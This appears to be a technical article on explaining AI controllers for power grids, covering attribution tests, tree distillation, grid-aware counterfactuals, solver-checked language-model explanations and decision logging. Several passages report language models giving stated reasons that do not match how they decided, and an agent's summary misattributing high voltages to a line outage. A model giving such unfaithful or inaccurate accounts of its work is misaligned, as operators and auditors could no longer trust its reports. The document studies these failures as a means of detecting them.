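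Even a perfect explanation of a neural network's scores may not explain the controller's action. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), the agent looks for a remedy only when a line exceeds 90% of its limit. A neural network then ranks the possible actions, and the agent simulates them in that order and carries out the first one that brings the highest line loading below 90%. If the agent carries out the third-ranked action, SHAP could explain why the network ranked it third, but the operator also needs to know that the first two did not bring the loading below 90% in simulation.

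### Testing an attribution

A bar chart looks equally convincing whether or not it is faithful, so developers need a way to test it. *XRL-LLM* adds a check in a physical simulation. According to the paper, earlier work by Zhang and colleagues used SHAP to show which grid measurements most influenced an agent's emergency actions, but did not check the results this way.

Its agent controls voltage on a simulated 33-bus distribution network, a local grid of the kind supplied by a TSO's high-voltage grid. It can switch capacitor banks, which raise the voltage nearby, and adjust the tap changers on transformers. In 50 test runs, it reduced the average number of buses outside the voltage limit from 10.7 to 0.9. To test an explanation, the researchers found the bus whose voltage had the largest share and changed the load there to bring the voltage closer to normal. They then recalculated all the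 voltages with a full alternating-current power flow. They counted the attribution as faithful if the agent then chose a different action.

The input with the largest share passed this test in 89% of cases under heavy load and 86% under critical load. When each of the three largest shares was tested separately, the pass rate rose from 52% under light load to 81% under critical load. Overall, SHAP passed in 65% of cases, more often than two other attribution methods. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the agent's behaviour around one state, passed in 53%, and gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes slightly, passed in 46%.

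Recalculating the power flow keeps the test states physically possible, which is better than changing one number in the agent's input. However, changing one load changes many voltages at once, so a different action shows that conditions in that part of the grid mattered, but it doesn't show that the agent was responding to that particular voltage. The test is also fairly easy to pass, since gradient attributions passed it almost half the time. The evaluation used 30 scenarios across four load levels, or seven or eight per level on average, so the percentages are rough. The SHAP result for critical load was 81% in the main test but 74% in the comparison of methods. A language model graded the written explanations that the system built from these attributions, and no operators took part.

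Engineers can also probe an agent with situations they design. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, with an agent that runs industrial air compressors. They varied inputs such as the pressure and the forecast demand, and looked at when the agent switched compressors on. For the 400 MW line, engineers could raise the neighbour's flow in small steps, recalculating the rest of the grid each time, until the agent proposes a busbar split. The flow at that point is a threshold that an operator can understand without any theory of credit.

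Bezold and colleagues also used gradients and SHAP. Averaged over many decisions, the results showed that system pressure and forecasts influenced the agent most, and the states of individual compressors less. Such averages help an engineer judge whether an agent has learned something sensible before anyone uses it. They are less useful to an operator assessing a single proposal, because the agent may have chosen that action for an unusual reason.

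### Copying the policy into a tree

In policy distillation, researchers run a trained network, called the teacher, in a simulator and record the grid states and the actions it chooses. They then fit a simpler model, the student, to these records. The student is often a decision tree because a tree reaches each decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is line 11 above 92%?", that ends at a leaf with an action.

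Developers then have to measure both the student's fidelity, which is the share of test states in which it chooses the same action as the teacher, and its control performance, which is how well it runs the grid by itself. High fidelity does not guarantee good performance, because the few differences may come at critical moments. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week, so a student with 99% fidelity would differ from its teacher about 20 times a week.

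Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tried this on Grid2Op's small test grid, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. Their teacher could choose among 219 topology-related actions. They recorded its behaviour only when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, because there is little to decide in calm conditions. For each recorded state, they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions.

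They used these records to build a 100-leaf decision tree and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees. They then compared both students with the teacher and with an agent that does nothing, on 100 episodes that were not used in training and lasted up to three weeks each.

| | Doing nothing | Neural network (teacher) | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with the teacher's top choice | – | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
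| Average reward | 1,821 | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Average steps survived, out of 6,048 | 1,584 | 3,884 | 4,728 | 4,728 |
| Episodes completed, out of 100 | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |

Both copies ran the grid better than the original, but this does not show that trees are better controllers than neural networks. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that the original's training was incomplete and that it still chose partly at random, while the copies always choose the same action in the same state. They do not report a run in which the original always took its top choice, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing the randomness.

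The tree's task may also have been fairly simple. A single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action, a reconfiguration of substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves near the top of the tree reconfigure substation 3. The forest matched the teacher's actions much less often than the tree did, yet the two students survived almost the same total number of steps (472,804 and 472,802). This suggests that a few repeated actions produced most of the benefit. An agent that always reconfigured substation 8 would have been a useful extra baseline.

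A tree can control the grid well and still explain its teacher, the neural network, poorly. If the tree runs the grid, its path from the first question to the leaf is exactly how it chose the action. But if the network runs the grid and the tree only explains it, the tree's action differs from the network's top choice in 21.7% of the test states, so in those states the path explains an action the network did not prefer.

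Even where the teacher and the tree choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds compared them using permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the recorded states to measure how much a model depends on that input. The teacher depended most on line loadings, especially that of line 11, while the tree depended most on which busbar each element was connected to. They warn that this measure needs care when inputs are correlated, and shuffling, like SHAP, creates impossible grid states. Still, the difference is large enough to doubt that the tree's splits show why the teacher chose an action.

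Rules about busbars also leave out the reason for switching. A rule such as "if element 8 is on this busbar, reconfigure substation 8" doesn't include any overloaded line, so an operator can follow it without knowing what problem it solves. It may also fail when the same topology occurs with different power flows. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that rules about busbars may still be easier to audit because operators think about switching in those terms.

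The tree is 18 levels deep, so a decision can take up to 18 questions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which tests a tree on the simpler task of balancing a pole, uses depth to measure how much an auditor has to trace. It also measures how far the pole strays from upright and how often the controller reverses its force, because a tree can jump back and forth around a threshold where a neural network would respond smoothly. On a grid, this would mean repeatedly switching equipment. In one grid episode, the tree finished the three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, so Dmitruka and Freivalds call it a candidate that would need separate safety checks.

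In other energy applications, making a controller readable has reduced its performance. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) used data from Norther, a Belgian offshore wind farm, to test controllers that limit imbalance costs, which a producer pays when its output differs from its schedule. The neural policy reduced these costs by 93% and the readable version by 82%. The readable version still did better than a distilled decision tree and a simple price threshold like those often used in the industry.

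The same technique can describe a controller whose logic is unavailable. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) had no simple description of how a building's existing battery system worked. They therefore fitted a decision tree to its recorded behaviour. A TSO could do something similar with a vendor's closed software, but the tree would be reliable only for situations like those in the records.

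### Finding what would have changed the action

A counterfactual explanation answers the question "what would have had to be different for the agent to choose something else?" The usual method searches for a new input c that changes the output of a model f to the desired result y while staying close to the actual input x. Mohammadian, Van Boven and Baker (2025), in *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization*, give the standard form:

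c = arg min [ loss(f(c), y) + |x − c| ]

The first term is large when the model does not give the desired result, and the second grows with the distance from the actual state. The search looks for the input with the lowest total, but the formula does not require that input to be a possible state of the grid.

In the earlier invented example, losing the neighbouring line would raise the flow on the 400 MW line to 320 + 0.4 × 300 = 440 MW. Suppose the agent acts before any failure, splitting the busbar whenever the flow after that loss would exceed 400 MW. A search that changes one input at a time finds that the agent would have done nothing if the neighbour had carried 200 MW, since 320 + 0.4 × 200 = 400 MW.

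A change in demand or generation that lowers the neighbour's flow will normally also change the flow on the first line, so this answer may describe a state that cannot arise. Suppose each 1 MW reduction in a nearby town's demand, with a matching reduction at a power plant, lowers the flow on the line by 0.3 MW and on its neighbour by 0.5 MW. The line's flow after the failure then falls by 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 MW. To lower it from 440 to 400 MW, demand would have to be 80 MW lower. Before the failure, the line would then carry 296 MW and the neighbour 260 MW, so the line's flow after the failure would be 296 + 0.4 × 260 = 400 MW.

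"The agent would have left the grid alone if the town had used 80 MW less" is an explanation that the operator can check in a load-flow program. It also shows how sensitive the agent's choice is to the demand forecast. If the forecast is usually within 20 MW, a typical error would not change the choice. If the figure in the explanation were 5 MW instead of 80 MW, a small forecast error could change it.

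*A control system framework for counterfactuals* (De Paola, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine-learning methods for counterfactuals typically neglect the physics of the variables they change. A search for counterfactuals on a power grid has to include the power-flow equations, so that generation matches consumption plus losses and the flow on every line follows from the layout of the network. The search should change only things that could really have been different, such as demand or wind output, and recalculate the flows that result.

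The word "counterfactual" has another meaning in this field. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) uses it for simulating different actions from the same grid state, which shows the consequences of each action but not the controller's reasons for choosing one.

### Counterfactuals that obey the grid equations

Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, built the grid equations into the search. They explain conventional dispatch software, which finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of lines and power plants. The user specifies the result they expected. Their method then looks for the smallest total change in demand that would make this result the cheapest one:

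minimise |demand − actual demand|, such that the cheapest valid dispatch for the new demand meets the user's expectation

This is one optimisation inside another, because every candidate for the new demand needs its own cheapest dispatch.

In an example with five buses, the cheapest power plant could produce 500 MW, but the software used only 234 MW. A user asks why it did not produce at least 400 MW. The answer is that it would have done so if demand at one bus had been 190 MW instead of 140 MW, because the extra demand would have relieved congestion on one of the lines. Engineers often look for the cause in a line's shadow price, which shows how much money a slightly higher limit would save, but here the highest shadow price was on a different line.

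Speed is a problem on larger grids. Fritz and Bukhsh generated 200 questions for each test grid and allowed ten minutes per answer. On the 300-bus grid, the two methods without shortcuts found no answers for this type of dispatch. A version that used patterns from earlier solutions to narrow the search found answers to all the questions, in 6.6 seconds on average and 29 seconds at most. But this shortcut sometimes misses the smallest change. On a 57-bus grid, its answers changed demand by an average of 10.2% of the peak, compared with 4.3% for the most accurate method.

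The method uses the DC approximation and does not yet include the N-1 rule. A computer generated the questions, and no operators judged the answers. The method's first users may well be outside the control room. Fritz and Bukhsh describe pressure on Great Britain's system operator to explain "skips", in which it accepts a more expensive offer instead of a cheaper one.

Mohammadian and colleagues studied a situation closer to an emergency, in which no dispatch can satisfy all the limits. They trained a neural network and a decision tree to recognise such cases from the loads. They then ran a counterfactual search for several different sets of load changes that would make a valid dispatch possible, and checked the results with a conventional solver, again using the DC approximation. On grids with 30 and 300 buses, the method restored a valid dispatch in every test case that lacked one.

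A direct optimisation also solved these cases, with smaller load changes on average. The counterfactual search has the advantage of offering several options, which helps when an operator cannot reduce demand at a particular location. As with the dispatch software, no operators tested it. The model it explains detects when the limits cannot all be met, but does not choose actions over time as an agent would.

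Work on counterfactual explanations for learned grid agents has hardly begun. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, list counterfactuals as future research and cite a survey that found the current methods for reinforcement learning limited. One difficulty is that an agent's earlier actions helped create the grid's current state. If an operator asks why the agent is splitting a busbar, the most useful answer may be that it opened another one an hour ago. A counterfactual that changes only the present demand would not reveal this.

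### Should the controller be readable from the start?

All three methods can explain a neural network after its training, an approach called post-hoc explanation. Some researchers prefer models that people can read directly. Dmitruka and Freivalds cite a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued that high-stakes decisions call for such models. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong about some decisions, and the user usually cannot tell which ones.

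The distilled tree disagreed with its teacher network in 21.7% of states. If the tree also runs the grid better, there is little reason to keep the network in charge and use the tree to explain it. A readable controller is also easier to check before use. An engineer can examine a tree with 100 leaves one leaf at a time, whereas proving that a neural network never takes an unsafe action is an NP-complete problem, as Marzari and colleagues note, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

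Defenders of neural networks can argue that readable models will not perform well enough on large grids. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a single substation with 20 elements can have more than a million possible actions. A tree with 100 leaves can choose among at most 100. This limit already mattered on the 14-substation grid, where the tree could not have reproduced all 149 actions the teacher used in the recorded states. Engineers can allow more leaves, but the model can then become too large for anyone to read as a whole, like the forest with about 190,000 nodes.

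The available comparisons do not establish how much performance is lost by using a readable model. The wind farm controller lost 11 percentage points. Mohammadian and colleagues' decision tree, with only four levels, was 92.0% accurate at identifying whether a valid dispatch existed on the 300-bus grid, compared with 86.3% for the neural network. But that network was small, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer, and recognising a problem is easier than choosing a series of actions to solve it. Dmitruka and Freivalds say that their result on a small grid does not prove that the approach will scale.

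The 2026 competition entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues is better evidence against the need for a black box, because it did well on a 118-substation grid without a learned policy. Its code is too complex to fit in a small tree, but an engineer can trace each action to the simulated flows and the scoring rule that selected it. Real transmission grids are much larger, so neural networks may still be necessary there. For now, developers who choose a neural network for its performance should have to show that it beats an explicit method on the same grid, since they are giving up a controller whose reasons they could read.

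A compromise is to let a neural network propose actions and have readable rules limit what it can do. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Explainable Decision-Making in Autonomous Grid Operations* (2025), a preprint without peer review, a network proposes settings for capacitor banks and batteries on a simulated 33-bus distribution network. One rule requires the controller to switch on a nearby capacitor bank if the voltage falls below 0.95 of its normal value. If a proposal breaks a rule, the software replaces it with the closest permitted action:

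chosen action = the permitted action a with the smallest value of (a − proposed action)²

The software then stores the list of rules that applied as the explanation. This explanation is faithful for the part of the decision that the rules determined. If the network proposes 40 units of reactive power and a rule limits the output to 30, the list explains why the controller stopped at 30. If the network proposes 20 units and no rule applies, the list is empty, and the operator learns that the action was permitted but not why the network chose it.

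## Can a language model explain a grid decision reliably?

Attribution charts and decision trees take practice to read, so some researchers have turned to language models, which can answer an operator's question in ordinary sentences. A language model can report load-flow results accurately if other software calculates the numbers and checks them in the finished text. Its explanation of why an agent chose an action is less reliable, because checking the numbers does not confirm that the stated reason was the real one.

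### Describing an action or planning it

In the simpler design, a language model describes what other software has done. In *GridMind* (2025), for example, a user asks the system to solve a 118-bus test grid and identify the elements that most need reinforcement. The language model calls programs that calculate power flows and simulate failures, then reports their results.

A language model can describe another agent's actions. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), the model receives the agent's latest observation, the agent's estimates before and after that observation, a forecast and the chosen action, then writes one sentence explaining the action. It doesn't receive scores for the actions the agent rejected, so its explanation of why the agent preferred this one is a guess. If a model describes SHAP values instead, as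 in *XRL-LLM*, any errors in those values carry over into the text.

In the other design, the language model itself plans the action. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model that writes lists of grid actions, which other programs can check before anyone carries them out.

A planning system may still produce its explanation in a separate step. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents. A planner proposes actions, an executor tries them on a copy of the grid, and a validator undoes them if they don't help or if they cause new problems. A summariser then explains the solution to the user.

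The planner must reply with only a list of commands, so it gives no reasons. Its instructions are to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut demand last. If it opens a switch, that order may be the main reason, but the summariser works from the final grid and the list of actions, so it could easily give the lower line loading as the reason instead. Zhang and colleagues present the system as an exploration, not a finished product.

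### How one agent repairs a grid

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, tested a planning agent called GridDebugAgent on simulated faults. It uses GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and works as follows:

1. Conventional code collects data about the grid and classifies the problem, for example as an overloaded line or a voltage outside its limits.
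2. The language model chooses an action, such as changing a generator's settings, switching a line or cutting demand.
3. A load-flow program recalculates the grid with that action in place.
4. The language model reads the remaining violations and tries again, for up to 50 rounds.
5. When it stops, it writes a summary of the problem and the repair.

The researchers ran 13 scenarios on each of three test grids. The scenarios included line outages, overloads, voltage problems and cases where the load-flow program could not find a solution. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o one attempt at each scenario, with the same kinds of action available but no access to the load-flow program.

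| | 14 buses | 30 buses | 57 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios GridDebugAgent fully repaired, out of 13 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Scenarios the single attempt fully repaired, out of 13 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total violations before and after GridDebugAgent | 48 → 8 | 128 → 67 | 321 → 162 |

GridDebugAgent repaired 17 of the 39 scenarios and removed about half of all violations. The comparison shows that several attempts with a solver work better than one attempt without one. The comparison does not show whether the language model adds anything, because the researchers did not test it against a conventional search using the same tools. A repair that cuts customers' demand also counts the same as one that only changes a generator's settings.

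The agent's performance fell quickly as the grids grew. The average number of tool calls rose from 13.0 on the smallest grid to 42.5 on the largest, where the agent often ran out of rounds and four scenarios ended without a load-flow solution. A newer language model might do better, but real transmission grids are far larger than the largest one tested.

These figures come from recalculating the repaired grid, so a false claim of success in the agent's summary would not improve them. But they do not measure whether the agent's explanations were right.

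### A fluent reason can be wrong in two ways

An explanation can misstate the condition of the grid or the reasons for a decision. The simplest error of the first kind is a wrong number. When Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add up three electrical loads, it gave the total reactive power as 100 var, although its own figures for active and apparent power implied 154.7 var. It presented the wrong total in the same way as the correct answers beside it.

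Newer models also made large errors when they had to calculate a whole grid without a solver. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 40 variations of each test grid. The average error in a line's flow was 2 to 5 MW on the 14-bus grid and 54 to 99 MW on the 118-bus grid, depending on the model. A 54 MW error on the invented 400 MW line would turn a loading of 93% into 106.5%. When the same models called a load-flow program and reported its results, the average error was below 0.003 MW on every grid.

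*PS-HalluBench* (2026), a set of test questions about power systems, covers other mistakes of this kind. A language model may invent a connection between two parts of the network, misjudge a limit, accept a false assumption in the question, or answer without enough information.

A statement can also be wrong even when every number in it is right. In one published example, a user tells GridDebugAgent to disconnect a line and report any problems. The load-flow program calculates voltages of 1.07 times normal at bus 5 and 1.09 times normal at bus 7, both above the 1.05 limit. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators, and the next calculation shows no violations. In its summary, the agent then gives the line outage as the cause of the high voltages.

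The summary is probably wrong to attribute the high voltages to the outage. In another example by Rojas and colleagues, with every line of a 14-bus grid in service, buses 5 and 7 have exactly the same voltages as in this one. If both examples use the same grid, as the matching figures suggest, the voltages were already too high before the outage. An operator who believed the summary might expect the problem to disappear once the line was back.

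### Do stated reasons match real ones?

A language model can also describe the grid correctly but give a false reason for its choice. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether this reasoning reflects how the models actually decided.

In one common test, researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. In another test, they insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes both tests and notes that earlier studies found substantial unfaithfulness even in larger models.

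*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that the stated reasoning of models trained to reason at length is generally more faithful than that of other models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test of three such models with a similar result, but that test used only one kind of hint and a standard set of exam questions. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows the user. That would matter in a control room, where an operator is more likely to read a short summary than pages of reasoning.

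A TSO should therefore treat a language model's stated reason as a claim to test, although none of this evidence gives an error rate for grid decisions.

A model's instructions can make it more likely to give false reasons. In *Triggers and Diagnostics*, the researchers asked the model to explain why the agent chose an action, which implied that the action was right. They also told the model to focus on practical implications and leave out the mathematics, which discouraged it from checking the figures. They therefore regard their failure rates as upper bounds and suggest a neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the state of the grid. They had not yet tested that question.

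### Checking the text against a solver

The main remedy is to let a language model report a number only if a trusted program calculated it and the result passed a check. Rojas and colleagues call this a solver-grounded design. The check covers the physical limits of the grid and also compares each number in the text with the program's output:

a number passes if |number in the text − calculated number| ≤ tolerance

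They suggest tolerances of 1% for line flows and one cent for costs. If any number falls outside its tolerance, the system should try again or tell the user it has no verified answer.

For the invented 400 MW line, suppose the software drafts this sentence about option A: "The agent chose to split the busbar because this avoids 14,400 euros of redispatch and keeps the line at 93% if its neighbour fails." Both numbers match the calculated cost and flow (372 MW), so they pass. If the draft had given the loading as 83%, or 332 MW, the software would have rejected the sentence because the 40 MW difference is far above the tolerance of about 4 MW.

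The software has to check what each number refers to as well as its value. The sentence "The line stays at 93% or below after any failure" uses a number from the load-flow results, but it is false because the loading reaches as much as 97% after other failures. It is safer to have conventional code insert the numbers, each labelled with its line and failure, so that the language model never has to copy them.

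Developers can extend the check to some statements without numbers. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a different system from GridMind, marks loadings within 5% of the limit as borderline. With a similar rule, software could reject the phrase "comfortably within limits" for a line loaded to 97% of its limit. It could also test the claim that a line outage caused a high voltage by restoring that line in the simulation and recalculating.

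Omissions are harder to catch, since the sentence about option A is accurate but leaves out the 97%. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, designed a benchmark that penalises such gaps. An agent has to find the most dangerous of 1,035 possible double line outages on a 39-bus grid, and it may check only 80 of them. Hidden software calculates all 1,035 and counts the dangerous ones that the agent failed to report with evidence:

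false-safe rate = dangerous cases missing from the verified report ÷ all dangerous cases

The benchmark labels 52 cases on each version of the grid as dangerous but lets the agent report only 20, so even a perfect report misses 32 of them, for a score of 62%. This score is useful for comparing agents, but it is not the probability that an agent will wrongly call a grid safe.

### The error that the check cannot catch

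Checking an explanation against a solver cannot show whether it gives the real reason for the choice. The sentence about option A would pass even if the planner had no cost data and so could not have chosen A for the saving. Rojas and colleagues say their number check measures "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the text matches the solver's output.

Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the factor it names. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which builds a new version of the question around the factor the model called decisive. For option A, engineers could set the price of redispatch to zero and run the planner again. If the planner still splits the busbar, the saving was not decisive. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so engineers would have to repeat the test several times. They would also need the original prompt and output,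 so the TSO must have stored both.

A simpler design makes the real reason available from the start. Conventional code can choose an option by a written rule, such as the cheapest one that meets the N-1 criterion, and then pass the rule and the scores to the language model. The model still has to word them correctly, but it doesn't have to infer why the code chose that option.

*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its system restores supply after outages and explains both the chosen and rejected plans using the evaluations it used to choose between them. However, a language model also takes part in that choice, so it could weigh the evaluations differently from how the explanation describes.

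### What MIT and PNNL have tested

In *Toward An Explainable Electric Power Grid Operation Assistant Using Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at MIT, Ravichandran (2025) tested several language-model agents, some of which could use tools, in the L2RPN environment. The agents did better in scenarios that required exploring different actions, but struggled in steady operation, which makes up most of an operator's day. Limited computing power restricted the choice of model and the length of the scenarios. These results show how well the agents ran a simulated grid, not whether their explanations were accurate or useful to operators.

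The work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is mostly at the planning stage. *Connecting Minds* (Chen and Anderson, 2025), a report for the laboratory, proposes twenty uses for language models at electric utilities, five of them in power system operations. For each use, it gives the purpose, the approach, and example inputs and outputs.

PNNL (2026) announced in July that its planned work with Amazon Web Services would include neuro-symbolic AI, which combines the pattern recognition of machine learning with explicit knowledge, in this case of grid physics. PNNL presents this approach as a response to the errors that language models make. Possible uses include deciding where to shut off power during wildfires and how to keep power flowing during a hurricane.

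PNNL says the operations centre it will use is a simulated control room, and the July announcement contains no results. Built-in physics could stop a tool from recommending an action that would overload a line, but PNNL would still have to test whether the tool's explanations reflect how it reached its recommendations.

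## What should be recorded with each decision?

Engineers can test an agent's stated reason only if someone kept the data, the prompt and the output from the time of the decision. A decision record is the stored data that lets a person reconstruct one decision, its explanation and the operator's response. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, wants its grid and market software to be reproducible and traceable. *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (Tirupati and Fu, 2025) lists regulatory compliance and legal disputes among the reasons.

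A TSO can decide what to record by starting from the people who will use the record: the operator deciding now, the operator taking over the shift, the investigator after an incident, and the developer improving the agent. Logging everything the software produces would create an enormous record that might still lack something one of them needs later.

### Four uses of a record

When making a decision, the operator needs to know how old and complete the data are, as well as the grid state, the options and the limits checked. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a language-model assistant for a simulation of the Greek transmission network. The software keeps missing measurements marked as missing instead of converting them to zero. If a load-flow calculation fails, it reports the result as unavailable, because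 "no violations found" would be misleading.

At a shift change, the incoming operator needs to know which actions are in force, when they end, and which proposals a colleague has already rejected. Suppose an operator rejects option A, the busbar split for the invented 400 MW line, and goes home at 14:00. The agent doesn't have the operator's reason, so it may propose option A again at 14:05. The next operator may accept it if they can't see the reason either.

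An investigator has to establish what the agent and the operator could have known at the time, which may be less than everyone knows afterwards. That requires the original data and forecast, the software versions, and what was on the screen. The investigator also has to compare the command with what the equipment did. A draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so under that definition a breaker that stayed closed when ordered to open belongs in the log.

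Developers need a record of the options the agent rejected as well as the one it proposed, because a poor proposal may mean that the agent scored a good option badly or never considered it. They also need the operator's reason and the outcome.

### Which fields have published support?

The closest thing to official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance covers critical infrastructure in general and recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components. It also recommends giving the AI a log identity separate from those of human and ordinary machine users, which lets an investigator see whether the AI or the operator opened a breaker.

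Two standards will add detail. The CEN draft of May 2026 lists changes in data quality, accuracy and security status among the events a log can include. It refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a draft of the international standard, under which human interventions, routine operation and automated monitoring all trigger logging. That draft sets no fixed list of fields. Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). ISO's catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence*, gives its status as "under publication".

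Aviation guidance is more specific about versions. In a draft concept paper, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks developers to version and archive their models, data sets and tools so that others can reproduce the results. EASA has announced a later draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning.

The most detailed list of fields comes from *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), in which an independent researcher proposes a format for recording automated decisions of any kind. He compared it with more than 25 existing formats and estimated its computing overhead from published benchmarks, but reports no trial in a working organisation.

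The table separates guidance, including drafts, from research proposals and from fields that follow only from the four uses.

| Field | Who needs it most | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time and data quality | Operator, investigator | Guidance: CISA for timestamps, CEN for data quality |
| Grid state and forecast | All four | Guidance: CISA for inputs; storing the forecast separately is an inference |
| Model and software version | Investigator, developer | Guidance: EASA, for aviation |
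| Candidate actions with scores | Operator, developer | Proposal: Solozobov |
| Limits checked, and limits not checked | Operator, investigator | Inferred from the uses |
| Confidence | Operator, developer | Proposal: Solozobov |
| Explanation as displayed | Investigator | Inferred from the uses |
| Operator's response, with time and reason | Next shift, developer | Guidance: VDE for logging interventions; proposal: Solozobov for time and reason |
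| Command sent | Next shift, investigator | Guidance: CISA for outputs and the agent's identity |
| Outcome | Investigator, developer | Proposal: Solozobov |

Solozobov accepts that logging cannot capture the alternatives inside a neural network, because the network holds no explicit list of them. This is less of a problem for many grid agents, which rank actions by giving each one a probability or by simulating several candidates. Software can store that ranking, but the ranking does not show why the network scored the actions as it did.

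His schema has no field for the explanation the person saw. The prototype by Mylonas and colleagues does store the answer it gives the user, along with the calculations behind it.

### Why store the explanation itself?

The record should include the original explanation as well as the grid data and the model, because an explanation generated later can differ from the original even if the agent's choice stays the same.

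In the SHAP example for option A, line loading had a share of 0.45 and outage status 0.25. Suppose an engineer later replaces the background states, which fill in the unknown inputs, with states from a windy month, when lines were more heavily loaded. The scores might change as follows:

| Inputs the agent knows | Score with the original background | Score with the new background |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.40 |
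| Line loading | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Outage status | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the new background, line loading adds 0.20 and outage status adds 0.30, whichever comes first, so these are their shares. The recomputed chart would put outage status first, while the operator saw a chart with line loading first, even though the agent, the grid state and the final score are the same.

A new random seed can have a similar effect, because SHAP then scores a different sample of input sets. If the developers have retrained the agent, the new explanation describes a different model. Text from a language model also varies because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build in randomness.

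The record should also show how the explanation was displayed. The screen might have shown 93% in large type and the 97% loading after other failures only on a page that the operator had to open. An investigator who recomputes everything will find both numbers and may conclude that the operator ignored a warning. To prevent this, the software can store either the exact text and figures with the version of the screen layout, or a picture of the screen.

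Recomputed explanations are still useful for answering questions that nobody asked at the time. They need a label with the date and software version, and they should be kept alongside the original.

### What does exact replay need?

An auditor can partially check a decision using only the stored scores and rules. *Brain API* (2026) describes software that chooses among the tools available to an AI agent. An auditor can use the stored ranking to find the highest-ranked tool that passed the rules, then confirm that the software chose it. This check takes little effort, and a grid agent could use it. The paper also compares the software's decision records with the logs of an ordinary checker, which admits or rejects one request at a time. The records contained enough information to answer all six of the paper's audit questions, while the logs contained enough to answer two. The full score is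 unsurprising because the developers also wrote the questions.

This check would miss a wrong score. If the software had calculated 83% for option A when the correct loading was 93%, the stored ranking would still lead to the stored choice. To find that error, an engineer has to run the calculation again. Exact replay means that the same software, given the same data, produces the same scores and the same choice. It requires:

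- every input as the agent received it, including missing and late values;
- anything the agent remembered, such as the switching it did an hour earlier;
- the network's weights, and the code that prepares its inputs and filters its outputs;
- the load-flow program with its settings, its limits and its list of failures;
- the random seeds, and the background states if the explanation used SHAP;
- the mathematical libraries and the type of processor.

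The last item is needed because computers round numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. EASA asks developers to assess differences between mathematical libraries, and warns that graphics processors may not always carry out operations in the same order. These rounding differences are usually harmless, but when two options have almost equal scores or a line is almost exactly at a threshold, the agent may choose a different action, and every later grid state in the replay will then differ as well.

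Time limits cause a larger problem because an agent that searches for five minutes will examine more options on a faster computer and may return a better one. The record should therefore include the number of options the agent examined. The assistant by Mylonas and colleagues limits the number of steps, which is easier to repeat than a limit in seconds, but its tools and language model still have separate time limits.

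A TSO that uses a language model over the internet cannot archive the model's weights, and the supplier may withdraw the model. The TSO then cannot reproduce the model's wording exactly and has to rely on the stored prompt and output. It can still replay the load flow and the choice of action if conventional software performed them.

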